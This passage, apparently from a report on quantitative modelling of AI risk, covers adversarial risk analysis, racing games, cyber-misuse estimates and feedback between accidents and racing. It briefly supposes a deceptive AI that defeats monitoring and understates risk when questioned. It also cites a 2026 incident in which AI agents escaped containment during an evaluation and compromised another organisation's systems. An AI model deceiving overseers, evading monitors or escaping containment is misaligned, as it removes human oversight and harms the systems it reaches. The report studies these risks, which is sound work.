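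But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B would work. With probability 0.4 the answer is no, and the attacker turns to A. Defending only against B then saves 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives on average, while protecting against both saves (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3) × 800,000 = 576,000. Brown and Cox also consider an attacker who can test both plans and prefers A if both would work. Their inputs give these expected deaths:

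| What the attacker can find out | Defend only against B | Protect against both |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B would work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each plan would work | 342,000 | 144,000 |

When the defender does not know which row applies, Brown and Cox recommend robust optimisation, which means choosing the policy whose worst case is least bad. Here, that policy is to protect against both. It results in 60,000 more expected deaths if the attacker can find out nothing, but 198,000 fewer if the attacker can test both plans.

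Their example shows that probabilities for an attacker's choices have to reflect what the attacker will know when choosing. Even a model of a perfectly rational attacker gives the wrong answer if it leaves this out. The example does not show that such probabilities are useless, since the calculation for each row uses them.

Records of past choices can be similarly misleading. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, attacks of type A have succeeded 46 percent of the time and attacks of type B only 11 percent. But B works better than A for both elite attackers (91 percent versus 50) and ordinary ones (10 percent versus 5). A looks more effective only because elite attackers have nearly always chosen it. If stronger defences against A pushed every attacker to B, the overall success rate would rise from 29 to 49 percent. Accident records for AI could have the same flaw. If only the most skilled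 developers take a certain shortcut, it may look safer than it would be for less skilled developers.

### Adversarial risk analysis

David Rios Insua, Jesus Rios and David Banks introduced a middle way in 2009, called adversarial risk analysis. The analyst keeps a probability for the other actor's choice but derives it from a model of that actor's decision. Rios and Rios Insua, in *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*, apply the method as follows:

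1. Draw the decision problem of the person the model advises, with the other actor's choice as a chance node.
2. Draw the other actor's decision problem, as far as the analyst understands it.
3. Give a probability distribution to each value or belief of the other actor that the analyst does not know.
4. Draw from these distributions many times, work out the actor's best choice each time, and use the share of draws in which each choice is best as its probability in step 1.

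Game theory usually assumes that players know one another's aims and beliefs, or at least agree on how likely each possibility is. Rios and Rios Insua find this "common knowledge" unrealistic for counterterrorism, where opponents try to hide such information. Their method requires only one side's view of the other.

Adversarial risk analysis also differs from an earlier method by Paté-Cornell and Guikema, which makes the probability of each attack proportional to its expected value for the attacker. If the only two possible attacks had expected values of 60 and 40, that method would give them probabilities of 60 and 40 percent, although an attacker who wanted the highest expected value would always choose the first. Adversarial risk analysis instead derives the probabilities from the analyst's uncertainty about what the attacker values and believes.

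One of Rios and Rios Insua's examples is a government deciding whether to put undercover marshals on flights. On a scale where the best outcome is 100, the government values a safe flight at 80 with marshals and 100 without them. A successful hijacking is worth 0 with marshals and 10 without. An attempt succeeds with probability 0.1 if there are marshals and 0.8 if there are none. Write q for the probability of an attempt:

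Expected value with marshals: 80 − 8q

Expected value without marshals: 100 − 72q

Marshals are therefore worth having if q is above about 0.31. To estimate q, the government has to think about how hijackers weigh success against failure. Hijackers also have to guess whether there will be marshals, so the government must consider what hijackers expect it to do, and potentially what they think it expects them to do. Rios and Rios Insua stop this regress when the analyst has no more information to add. The analyst then assigns a probability directly and tests whether the conclusion depends on it.

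The method changes the result for the developer and its safeguard. Suppose the modeller does not know that racing is worth 6 units, and thinks any value from 2 to 12 equally likely. Without the safeguard, the developer races if the value is above 7, which has a probability of 0.5. With the safeguard, it races if the value is above 3.5, which has a probability of 0.85. The probability of catastrophe is then:

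Without the safeguard: 0.5 × 8% + 0.5 × 1% = 4.5%

With the safeguard: 0.85 × 4% + 0.15 × 0.5% = 3.5%

The safeguard now reduces the risk, but by less than a quarter. A modeller who kept the probability of racing at 0.5 would have reported that the safeguard halved the risk, to 2.25 percent.

The result depends on the range of values, which is still the modeller's judgment. If the modeller thinks racing is worth between 4 and 7 units, the developer races only when the safeguard is in place, so adding the safeguard again raises the risk from 1 to 4 percent. The method also assumes that the developer weighs expected gains and losses, but a real company may follow habit or an internal rule, as in Murphy and Paté-Cornell's rule-based model of staff behaviour.

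### How rival developers differ from attackers

Terrorists want to cause harm, while a developer that cuts safety testing wants revenue, influence or a lead over its rivals, and would usually suffer in a catastrophe too. The defender-attacker-defender model assumes that the attacker tries to maximise whatever the defender tries to minimise. According to the National Research Council, the defender does better than the model predicts if terrorists have some other objective. The model is therefore cautious when applied to terrorism. Applied to a rival developer, the model would predict that the company releases the most dangerous system it can build, and a government could waste its budget preparing for that.

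Because developers would rather avoid a catastrophe, information can change their behaviour for the better. Suppose the developer in the safeguard example, before the safeguard exists, wrongly believes that racing raises the risk from 1 to only 5 percent. It would race, because the gain of 6 units exceeds the expected extra loss of 4. If a convincing study then puts the risk with racing at 8 percent, the developer holds back and the actual risk falls from 8 to 1 percent. A forecast of 8 percent would then no longer be right, but that is no reason to withhold the study, since it made a catastrophe less likely. A wrongly reassuring study would have the opposite effect.

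A modeller can publish the risk for each choice, here 8 percent with racing and 1 percent without, so that the forecast stays correct whatever the developer does after reading it.

Some actors in a model of AI catastrophe, including people who steal model weights, resemble terrorists. Brown and Cox point out that attackers' success rate depends on their patience. If a developer's defences are down one day in ten, an attempt on a random day succeeds with probability 0.1, but a thief who can recognise such a day and waits for it will always get in. The 0.25 probability of defences failing in the earlier theft example would therefore need to be the probability that they fail on the days thieves choose.

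### Games between racing states

A model needs to include both sides' decisions when each side's best choice depends on the other's. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, describes an earlier model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. That model relates competitors' research ability, enmity and uncertainty about one another to how many safety precautions they take, and so to the chance of a disaster. Abraham and colleagues note that the earlier model does not account for the incentives behind competitors' decisions to invest.

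In their own model of those incentives, two countries choose at the same time between a baseline strategy and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. One of them is certain to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. That country receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B, which reflects the benefits of adopting the technology later. If both choose the same strategy, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other is first with probability x, which is below 0.5. If at least one accelerates, both payoffs fall by c, which represents catastrophic risk.

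When the other country keeps to the baseline, accelerating brings an expected gain of (0.5 − x) × (A − B) and costs c. Suppose A is 30, B is 10 and x is 0.3, so that the gain is 0.2 × 20 = 4. The expected payoffs are:

| Choices | Cost of 3 | Cost of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the baseline | 20 each | 20 each |
| Only one accelerates | 21 for that country, 13 for the other | 19 for that country, 11 for the other |
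| Both accelerate | 17 each | 15 each |

With a cost of 3, each country does better by accelerating no matter what the other does, so both accelerate and end up with 17 instead of 20. This is a prisoner's dilemma. With a cost of 5, each country prefers to do what it expects its rival to do, whether that is keeping to the baseline or accelerating. Abraham and colleagues call this a coordination game, because both outcomes are stable and the countries have to find a way to settle on the better one.

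A safeguard can backfire here too, because halving the cost from 5 to 2.5 turns the coordination game into a prisoner's dilemma. Countries that had both kept to the baseline would now accelerate, and their payoffs would fall from 20 to 17.5 each. Unlike the developer in the earlier example, neither country gains from the safeguard.

This result depends on the assumption that two accelerating countries create no more risk than one, so a country whose rival is already accelerating adds no danger by joining in. Suppose instead that the risk lowers each country's payoff by 5 if one country accelerates and by 10 if both do. A country facing an accelerating rival would get 11 from keeping to the baseline and 20 − 10 = 10 from accelerating, so it would keep to the baseline. It would do the same facing a careful rival, so neither country would accelerate.

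Abraham and colleagues list this assumption among the model's limitations. Others are that the countries have identical payoffs and agree about the risks, and that the model leaves out any advantage from letting a rival go first and learning from its work. The model also assumes that governments direct their companies. In a version with repeated decisions, cooperation is easier if the baseline strategy yields better payoffs in the meantime and AGI is unlikely to arrive soon.

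The game assumes that countries agree about the risks, which is the kind of common-knowledge assumption that Rios and Rios Insua criticise. A modeller can relax it by treating the game's inputs as uncertain and using its results to set the probability of racing in a Bayesian network. Suppose the modeller thinks there is a 0.7 probability that both governments put the cost below 4, in which case they race, and a 0.3 probability that both put it above 4, in which case the two stable results are equally likely. The probability of a race is then 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85.

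The same calculation can compare policies. Suppose inspections would let the governments settle on the baseline whenever that result is stable, and new evidence of danger would lower the probability that they put the cost below 4 from 0.7 to 0.3:

| Policy | Probability of a race |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.85 |
| Inspections only | 0.70 |
| New evidence only | 0.65 |
| Both | 0.30 |

Together, the policies reduce the probability by 0.55, compared with 0.15 and 0.20 separately. Evidence gives the governments a reason to cooperate, and inspections let each check that the other is doing so. A modeller who estimated each policy's effect on a racing node separately and added the results would predict a reduction of only 0.35. Abraham and colleagues also conclude that cooperation needs both a shared view of the danger and a way to verify what the other side is doing.

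### When the choice belongs to the model's user

A laboratory that uses a model to plan its own safety work should not assign a probability, such as 0.4, to its own decision to cut safety testing, because the model is meant to help it make that decision. Managers who treat the 0.4 as a fact may prepare for shorter tests instead of preventing them. The National Research Council similarly criticized the bioterrorism assessment for representing the US government's defensive choices as random events, even though the government was the intended user. ASI-PATH avoids this problem by drawing its interventions as decision nodes.

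But other people still have to predict what the laboratory will do. A regulator cannot assume the laboratory will keep testing just because that would be the right decision. The laboratory's choice can therefore be a decision node in its own model and a chance node in the regulator's, preferably with a probability that depends on the regulator's policies.

Even the laboratory may need to predict its own later choices, because the managers who commission the model today may no longer be in charge, or may be under much more pressure, when a rival announces a release. Suppose the probability of catastrophe is 8 percent if the laboratory cuts testing and 1 percent if it does not. If today's managers set the later choice to "keep testing", the model gives a risk of 1 percent. If they instead assign a probability of 0.4 to testing being cut, the risk is 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 1 = 3.8 percent.

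The later choice should then be a chance node, preceded by a decision node for what the managers can do now. They might give an outside reviewer the power to block a release. If this lowers the probability of cutting tests from 0.4 to 0.1, the risk falls to 0.1 × 8 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.7 percent. If the modeller instead assumed that the laboratory would keep its promise, adding the reviewer would not lower the estimated risk.

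## Finding the probabilities

The worked examples so far use made-up probabilities. A real model needs an estimate for every row of every table. A modeller can reduce the number of estimates, but the rest still need evidence. The 2026 bow-tie shows what can go wrong when modellers infer estimates from texts about other questions.

### Fewer numbers for each table

A variable with five yes-or-no parents needs 32 probabilities. If each parent has three levels, such as low, medium and high racing, it needs 3⁵ = 243. The limits of the method that Jackson and colleagues list include the work of filling in large networks and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated estimates from experts. An expert is well calibrated if events they call 20 percent likely happen about 20 percent of the time.

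The noisy-OR formula from the earlier monitoring example cuts the 32 numbers to six. Write pᵢ for the probability that cause i, when present, defeats monitoring by itself, and λ for the leak, which covers causes that the model omits. Then:

P(monitoring fails) = 1 − (1 − λ) × the product of (1 − pᵢ) over the causes that are present

Suppose the leak is 0.05 and the five causes are racing (0.3), weak regulation (0.1), understaffing (0.2), poor security (0.2) and a deceptive AI (0.5). The probability that monitoring fails is 1 − 0.95 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.67 if only racing and the deceptive AI are present, and 0.81 if all five causes are present.

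If the modeller asks an expert how often monitoring fails when there is a race and none of the other four causes, the answer includes the leak. Here it would be 1 − 0.95 × 0.7 = 0.335, not 0.3. A modeller who enters 0.335 for racing and then adds the leak counts the leak twice. The modeller can remove the leak from the expert's answer, qᵢ, by entering pᵢ = 1 − (1 − qᵢ) / (1 − λ) instead.

Noisy-OR assumes that the causes act separately. A modeller can test this by asking experts to estimate a row of the probability table that the formula already predicts. In the example, the formula gives 1 − 0.95 × 0.7 × 0.8 ≈ 0.47 for racing combined with a shortage of staff. If experts estimate 0.9, those two causes need a full table.

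Intermediate variables can preserve such interactions with smaller tables. Racing, weak regulation and staff shortages could be the parents of "monitoring is rushed", while poor security and a deceptive AI could be the parents of "the AI can evade monitoring". These two variables would then be the parents of "monitoring fails". The three tables would have 8 + 4 + 4 = 16 rows, compared with 32 in a single table. This works if the causes in each group affect monitoring only through their intermediate variable.

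### From test scores to estimates of damage

The most detailed published procedure for filling in such a model comes from SaferAI. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe six steps:

1. Choose scenarios, each of which combines an attacker, a target and a type of attack. The paper's categories allow 560 combinations, so the modeller keeps those that are realistic, historically common and likely to change with AI.
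2. Divide each scenario into four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage if it does.
3. Estimate each factor for a baseline world in which AI gives attackers no real help.
4. Match each factor to a benchmark, a standard set of tasks for testing AI systems.
5. Ask experts what each factor would be if attackers had an AI that could solve tasks up to a certain difficulty, and repeat the question for about five levels.
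6. Fit probability distributions to the answers and combine them by simulation.

The expected damage per year is the product of the four factors. The probability of success is itself the product of the probabilities that each step of the attack succeeds, given that the previous step did.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by leading states. For their baseline for ransomware attacks on small and medium companies, they estimated that 10 criminal groups each make 200 attempts a year, that 6.4 percent of attempts succeed, and that each successful attack costs about $0.8 million. Multiplying these estimates gives a total cost of about $102 million a year.

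The baseline of 10 comes from multiplying a count of criminal groups by a series of fractions. Murray and colleagues started with about 700 criminal affiliates of ransomware services and assumed that 200 were groups of the right size and skill. They then assumed that 40 percent of these groups attack companies of the chosen size, that 40 percent of those both steal and encrypt data, and that 29 percent of those get in through a software flaw. The share that both steal and encrypt was hard to estimate. Some industry reports found data theft in more than 80 percent of ransomware cases, although theft does not always come with encryption. Using 80 percent instead of 40 would double the baseline.

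Records of attempts are even less consistent. One source counted 493 million ransomware attempts in 2022, or about 160,000 for each of the roughly 3,000 criminals the researchers estimated. That count may include every phishing email or automated scan. The figure of 200 attempts a year instead comes from records of successful attacks and a rough calculation of how many attacks a ten-person group could manage.

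### How the simulation combines the answers

Experts give a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lies between the two. They first answer alone, then discuss their reasons with the others and revise. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the researchers fit a PERT distribution, whose mean depends on its lowest value a, most likely value m and highest value b:

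mean = (a + 4m + b) / 6

Suppose the number of attackers is between 2 and 60, with 10 most likely. The mean is (2 + 40 + 60) / 6 = 17. Multiplying the most likely values, as in the $102 million calculation, can therefore give much less than the expected damage.

In each run, the computer picks one expert and draws all the factors from that expert's distributions. This keeps a pessimist's answers together, which avoids the problem that arose from averaging Bostrom's and Goertzel's positions separately for each condition.

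The simulation also does not link the number of attackers to their chance of success, though more criminals would presumably attack if success became more likely. Murray and colleagues leave the leak out of their OR gates for simplicity. Suppose an attacker can try two listed routes, which work with probabilities 0.3 and 0.2. Without a leak, the chance of success is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.44. A leak of 0.1 for unlisted routes would raise it to 0.50. The methodology's general formula for an AND gate needs correcting before reuse. As printed, it leaves a step that has not happened out of the product, when that step should make the product zero.

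### What the nine cyber models found

Human experts estimated the effect of AI only for the ransomware scenario. The researchers invited 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine took part. Each had to provide 50 sets of estimates in each of two rounds, one for every combination of ten factors and five levels of AI ability. The researchers used one benchmark per factor. Using two would have enlarged each factor's table to 5 × 5 = 25 combinations of levels and required 250 sets of estimates.

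For the other eight scenarios, the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulated five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. One human expert checked the results for implausible values.

In seven of the nine scenarios, expected damage was higher with the AI available in October 2025 than in the baseline. Phishing by amateurs had the largest relative increase. Expected damage was higher still with an AI that could solve all the benchmark tasks. No single factor explained most of the increase across the scenarios. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers, and AI systems have become more capable since October 2025.

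The simulated experts' estimates for ransomware show how uncertain the totals are. With the AI of October 2025, the middle 90 percent of simulated results ran from about $9 million to $1.7 billion a year. The most likely value was $103 million, close to the $102 million baseline. Comparing these two figures doesn't show how much AI adds, because the baseline is a simple product and the $103 million is the peak of a skewed distribution.

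Expected damage fell in two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts argued that AI tools might hinder skilled attackers. But they also tended to replace wide, lopsided baseline ranges with narrow, symmetrical ones, which lowers the average. Suppose an attack usually causes $1 million of damage but causes $11 million one time in ten, for an average of $2 million. If an estimator says that AI raises the damage to "about $1.2 million", the typical attack gets worse, but the average falls by 40 percent because the estimate leaves out the rare large loss.

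In the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 percent of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities were often lower, by as much as 70 percent. Multiplying the quantities compounds these gaps. If the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage were all 70 percent too low, their product would be 0.3³ = 0.027 times the correct value, or about a 37th of it. The human experts' estimate of the total increase was in some cases more than ten times the simulated one, so the eight scenarios without human estimates may understate the risk.

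The human answers had faults too. One expert gave a value a third of the baseline, apparently without considering it. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. The simulated experts sometimes gave a lower risk for an AI that could solve harder tasks, even though, under the instructions, it could also solve all the easier ones.

### What a benchmark score leaves to judgment

Once experts have linked benchmark tasks to risk, a modeller can enter a new AI system's score without asking them again. Benchmarks are also cheaper to repeat than trials in which people attempt a task with and without AI. But when AI systems solve every task, the benchmark can no longer distinguish a stronger system from a weaker one.

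The experts' estimates also assume that an AI able to solve a hard task can solve all the easier ones, but real systems don't follow this order. On BountyBench, a benchmark of real software flaws, one system solved tasks 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41 out of 47 ranked from easiest to hardest. These ranks add up to 113. The researchers credited the system with the first 14 tasks, because the numbers from 1 to 14 add up to 105 and including 15 would exceed 113. Under this rule, a system that solved only the hardest task, number 47, would get credit for the first nine. The estimated risk depends on this rule as well as on the experts' judgments.

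Some factors have no suitable benchmark. The researchers used Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, to inform estimates of whether victims would pay a ransom. The experts disagreed widely about this step, partly because an AI that is good at hacking may not be good at negotiating.

Loss of control poses a further difficulty because, as Murray and colleagues acknowledge, it has no baseline without AI. An expert can say that AI triples the number of phishing attacks, but a multiplier doesn't work for loss of control because any multiple of zero is zero. So the modeller has to ask for the absolute probability of an event that nobody has observed.

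### The Berkeley network for phishing

The other leading proposal is a method for deciding when a risk has become too high. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) present it in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, a white paper from the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity in Berkeley. They criticise AI developers' existing thresholds for relying on yes-or-no tests and undefined words such as "meaningful" and "significant". They propose breaking each threshold into measurable variables and joining these in a Bayesian network, whose final node could have states such as low, medium, high and intolerable. SaferAI also uses Bayesian networks for its calculations, so the two proposals differ more in purpose than in mathematics.

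The white paper uses phishing as its example. Variables for the attack include how convincing AI-written messages are, how well AI can tailor them to a victim and how much of the work it can automate. Variables for the defence include email filters and staff training. Arrows lead from these variables to another for whether an employee opens a malicious email.

An experiment by Heiding and colleagues, which the white paper cites, shows why both groups belong in the network. Fully automated AI phishing got 54 percent of recipients to click a link, the same as phishing by human experts, while ordinary phishing got 12 percent. The study also found that a language model could detect 97.25 percent of phishing messages without false alarms. If every AI-written message had to pass a filter that good, only about 1.5 percent (0.0275 × 0.54) would reach a recipient and get a click. A real attacker would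 adapt to the filter, so the calculation shows only how strongly the result depends on the defence.

The researchers suggest giving expert opinion a weight equal to a certain number of observations, then adding real data. Suppose experts expect a click rate of 30 percent, and the modeller treats this as 15 clicks from 50 messages. If a new trial finds 54 clicks from 100 messages, the updated rate is (15 + 54) / 150 = 46 percent. With a weight of 500 messages instead, the rate would be (150 + 54) / 600 = 34 percent. The modeller therefore needs to justify the weight as carefully as the estimate.

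Phishing records do not separate the effect of AI from the effects of other changes. An industry group observed about 1.13 million attacks in the second quarter of 2025, roughly four times as many as in the same quarter of 2020, but these counts do not show how much of the increase, if any, was due to AI.

The white paper does not work out a set of probabilities, and Jackson and colleagues say that no standard method exists for deriving probabilities from test results. SaferAI has tried to obtain them by questioning experts. Even a complete network would not determine what probability is intolerable, which the white paper treats as a decision for society.

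### Why racing and regulation are harder to estimate

Both projects include some background conditions. SaferAI estimates the number of attackers and sets a level of defence for each target, and the Berkeley network has variables for filters and training. Neither SaferAI's four factors nor the white paper's sample variables include racing or regulation. The cyber models assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI and that defenders do not respond to the new threat.

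Access would be a natural place to connect racing to these models. Murray and colleagues suggest adding a factor for the probability that attackers get past an AI system's safeguards. It should multiply only the added risk, because attackers can still act without AI:

expected damage = baseline + access × (damage with unrestricted AI − baseline)

Suppose attackers cause $100 million of damage a year at baseline and $250 million with unrestricted AI. Suppose they get access to it with probability 0.9 during a race, when developers hurry their safeguards, and 0.4 otherwise. The expected annual damage is then $235 million with a race and $160 million without one. Multiplying $250 million by 0.4 would give $100 million, which is the baseline, as if the safeguards had removed all the added risk.

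The equation is simple, but the 0.9 and the 0.4 are hard to find. The usual sources are more informative about attacks than about the effects of a race:

| Source | Evidence about a cyberattack | Evidence about how racing affects safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Incident records | Many past attacks and losses, though failed attempts often go unreported | Few cases, and no record of what the same developer would have done without a race |
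| Benchmarks | Repeatable measurements of what an AI system can do | No direct measurement of how developers behave |
| Domain experts | Knowledge of how attacks succeed and fail | Knowledge of particular companies, which may not apply to others |
| Forecasters | Practice in giving probabilities for events that can soon be checked | Possible forecasts of whether developers shorten tests after a rival's release |
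| Language models | Cheap estimates for thousands of factors | Mostly a restatement of published opinion |

Regulation has the same problem. A few developers build the most advanced AI systems, and a new law often takes effect while the technology and the competition are changing. Murray and colleagues do not claim that their method works for diffuse risks that develop through cascading effects over time. A modeller can still include racing and regulation, but should give their probabilities wide ranges and state which numbers rest on judgment alone.

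Forecasters cannot simply replace experts on the larger questions. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, notes that estimates from domain experts and superforecasters differ by roughly a factor of ten. Superforecasters are people with unusually good records on questions that have already been settled, but nobody can check an estimate of existential catastrophe in time to learn which group was better.

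### Asking AI systems about AI risk

In November 2026, Kauk asked 241 language models from 33 developers for the probability that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The wording matched a question that 1,321 AI researchers had answered in an earlier survey:

| | Median | Middle 90% of answers | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 10% | 3.5 to 15.8% | 4.6 points |
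| AI researchers | 5% | 0 to 70% | 23.0 points |

Part of the difference arises because each language model's figure is an average of five answers, while each researcher answered once. A rough calculation from the study's reliability figures suggests that the models' single answers would have a standard deviation of about 6 points, still only a quarter of the researchers'.

The agreement is weak evidence that 10 percent is right. The systems' training texts overlap and probably include the surveys, and 18 percent of the systems' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. If n estimates have equally large errors and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, their average is only as accurate as the average of n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ] independent estimates. With 241 estimates and a correlation of 0.5, that is about two independent estimates. Combining the systems' answers with the surveys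 would also count some of the same opinions twice.

Developers also train their systems to answer sensitive questions in particular ways, so the figure may partly reflect a company's choices. More expensive systems, which are usually more capable, gave higher estimates. The typical estimate was 7.0 percent at the lowest prices and 13.2 percent at the highest. This could be because the more expensive systems understand more, or because they were trained differently.

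Another problem is that the AI being questioned might itself be dangerous, and a deceptive system would have a reason to understate the risk. If safe and deceptive systems would each give a reassuring answer 80 percent of the time, getting that answer doesn't change the probability that the system is deceptive.

SaferAI's cyber models contain a milder version of this circularity. Claude Sonnet 4.5 estimated how much damage attackers could do with current AI, and its own score on Cybench helped define "current". Its low estimates for some quantities could have ordinary causes, such as too little variety among the simulated experts. A modeller can limit the problem by using several unrelated AI systems, keeping their estimates separate from human ones, and having people check a sample of the factors.

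Kauk also asked the systems to name the most likely primary cause of a catastrophe, using the four categories from Hendrycks and colleagues. On average, 88 percent of answers named rogue AI and 10 percent named an AI race. Racing may still contribute to more than 10 percent of possible catastrophes, because a race can lead a developer to release an AI that it cannot control. Asking for the primary cause forces a choice between the direct failure and the condition behind it. To fill in a causal model, the modeller should instead ask for the probability of losing control with a race and without one.

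## Allowing for feedback and time

The diagrams so far mostly treat racing as a cause of accidents, but accidents may also slow racing by leading to public alarm or new regulation. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' views, quotes an anonymous participant who says that racing increases lobbying for deregulation. If that lobbying works, the weaker rules could speed up racing.

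### Why the diagrams cannot contain loops

A fault tree explains each event by the events below it, so it does not work if an event is among its own causes. Suppose company A races if its investors demand it or if company B is racing, and company B follows the same rule. If no investors demand a race, the rules allow two outcomes: neither company races, or each races because the other does. The tree cannot determine which happens.

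*Analytic Methods to Calculate Fault Trees with Loops* (2016) explains that the usual calculation with minimal cut sets works only for trees without loops. NASA's handbook gives the general advice to cut the loops, but the 2016 paper warns that simply deleting a loop is incorrect. The analyst has to build an equivalent tree that has no loops.

In a Bayesian network, a loop can make the probabilities inconsistent. Suppose racing brings an accident with probability 0.3, and there are no accidents without racing. Suppose also that racing has probability 0.4 if there is an accident and 0.8 if there is none. Multiplying each variable's probability given its parent, as the network's formula requires, gives:

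- racing and an accident: 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12
- racing and no accident: 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56
- an accident without racing: 0.6 × 0 = 0
- neither: 0.2 × 1 = 0.20

These four cases cover every possibility, so their probabilities should add up to 1, but they add up to 0.88. This happens because the 0.3 refers to racing before the accident and the 0.4 to racing after it, and a single racing node cannot represent both.

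### A copy of each variable for each year

The standard solution is a dynamic Bayesian network, which has a separate node for each variable in each period. *Gene regulatory network inference* (2018) describes its use in biology, where genes often regulate one another in loops. In the racing example, an arrow runs from racing in year one to an accident in year one, and arrows run from both to racing in year two. No arrow goes back in time, so there is no loop.

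Suppose racing has probability 0.6 in year one, and a year of racing leads to a visible accident with probability 0.3. Racing then continues into year two with probability 0.4 after an accident and 0.8 without one. If there is no race in year one, a race starts in year two with probability 0.2. As before, these figures are assumed.

| Year one | Probability | Probability of racing in year two | Product |
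|---|---|---|---|
| Racing, with a visible accident | 0.18 | 0.4 | 0.072 |
| Racing, without one | 0.42 | 0.8 | 0.336 |
| No racing | 0.40 | 0.2 | 0.080 |

The products add up to 48.8 percent, the probability of racing in year two. A modeller who deleted the arrow from accidents to racing and used 0.8 for every racing year would get 56 percent.

Suppose a safeguard halves the probability of a visible accident in a racing year, to 0.15. The probability of racing in year two becomes 0.09 × 0.4 + 0.51 × 0.8 + 0.08 = 0.524. A single-period tree would show fewer accidents but not the increase in racing.

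If the same probabilities apply every year, the gap grows slightly:

| | Racing without the safeguard | Racing with the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Year one | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| Year two | 48.8% | 52.4% |
| Year three | 43.4% | 48.3% |
| Long run | 38.5% | 43.5% |

In the long run, the safeguard reduces visible accidents by 43 percent instead of 50 percent, because there are more racing years in which they can happen.

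This is a reason for concern about measures that hide small failures without preventing large ones, but it is not a good reason to reject safeguards. Suppose a catastrophe has a probability of 8 percent in a racing year and 1 percent in any other year. If a safeguard prevents only minor accidents, the extra racing raises the risk of catastrophe in year two from 4.4 to 4.7 percent. If the safeguard also made catastrophes 6 percent less likely, it would offset that increase, and if it halved their probability, the risk would fall to 2.3 percent.

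*A Structurally and Temporally Extended Bayesian Belief Network Model* (2013) makes an exception for feedback that has reached equilibrium, which an ordinary network can still represent because the long-run figures no longer change from year to year. This exception is little help with AI, where the technology and the competition may change long before any equilibrium.

### Whether accidents slow the race

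The example assumes that accidents make racing less likely, but *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that a limited disaster would do little to slow a winner-takes-all race unless it changed the payoffs, for instance by leading governments to make developers liable for harm. Such a disaster could even speed the race up if developers held certain beliefs about themselves and their rivals.

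If racing continued with probability 0.9 instead of 0.4 after an accident, the probability of racing in year two would be 57.8 percent without the safeguard and 56.9 percent with it. The safeguard would then slightly reduce racing, so the modeller has to justify the direction of the feedback as well as its size.

The size of the danger may matter too. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two companies face a shared risk of disaster. The companies can keep racing forever when the risk is low, but not when it is high. By that logic, an accident might change nothing unless it convinced the companies that the risk was high.

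Years without an accident can also make the next year more dangerous. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) describes how NASA engineers recorded erosion of the space shuttle's O-ring seals for years before the *Challenger* disaster. Each safe flight made it easier to approve the next. The paper argues that AI releases without a catastrophe similarly make it harder to argue for stricter standards. Barkett and colleagues chose their cases because investigators had documented those disasters thoroughly, so the cases show how standards drift but not how often that drift ends in failure.

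A record without accidents is still some evidence of safety. Suppose a system is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and a dangerous one has a visible accident with probability 0.3 each year. After three years without an accident, the probability that the system is dangerous falls from 50 to 26 percent. This evidence applies only to that system, so if the developer replaces it with a more capable one, the modeller should not reuse the 26 percent.

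Delays complicate the diagram further. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models a race in which a company's internal AI capabilities become visible and create risk only after a deployment lag. If the lag is two years, the arrow from racing in year one should go to accidents in year three.

### More parameters and little evidence

Suppose a model has five yes-or-no variables (racing, regulation, security, public alarm and accidents), and each depends on all five in the previous year. Each variable then needs a table of 32 probabilities, so moving the model forward one year takes 160. If each variable depends only on itself and two others, 40 are enough. The modeller can reuse these numbers every year, but only by assuming that an accident would affect racing in 2030 as it does today.

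Evidence for such numbers is scarce. Barkett and colleagues cite an incident from July 2026 in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped containment during an evaluation and compromised another organisation's systems. One case is not enough to estimate how often accidents slow a race. Even if there were ten comparable cases and racing continued after four of them, the 95 percent confidence interval for the 0.4 would run from about 0.12 to 0.74. Across that range, the safeguard in the two-year example would increase racing by about 0.5 to 6 percentage points.

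Researchers in other fields can often learn from repeated histories. *Inferring Skin-Brain-Skin Connections from Infodemiology Data using Dynamic Bayesian Networks* (2024) fits its network to data from many counties over time, but AI risk modellers have only one global AI race to learn from. Jackson and colleagues conclude that current methods cannot handle the many variables in AI risk and their changing interactions. A modeller can keep the network small by copying only the variables in the most important feedback loop for each time step.

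### Simulating the loop

Other methods allow loops from the start, but each gives something up:

| Method | How it represents feedback | What the modeller gives up |
|---|---|---|
| System dynamics | Quantities that rise and fall at rates depending on one another | Differences between individual developers, and probabilities unless the inputs vary at random |
| Agent-based model | Simulated developers and states that respond to one another | Simplicity, since the result can depend on many assumed rules |
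| Fuzzy cognitive map | Positive and negative arrows of different strengths, with loops allowed | Numerical precision |
| STPA | Controllers that act on a process and receive information about it | Probabilities |

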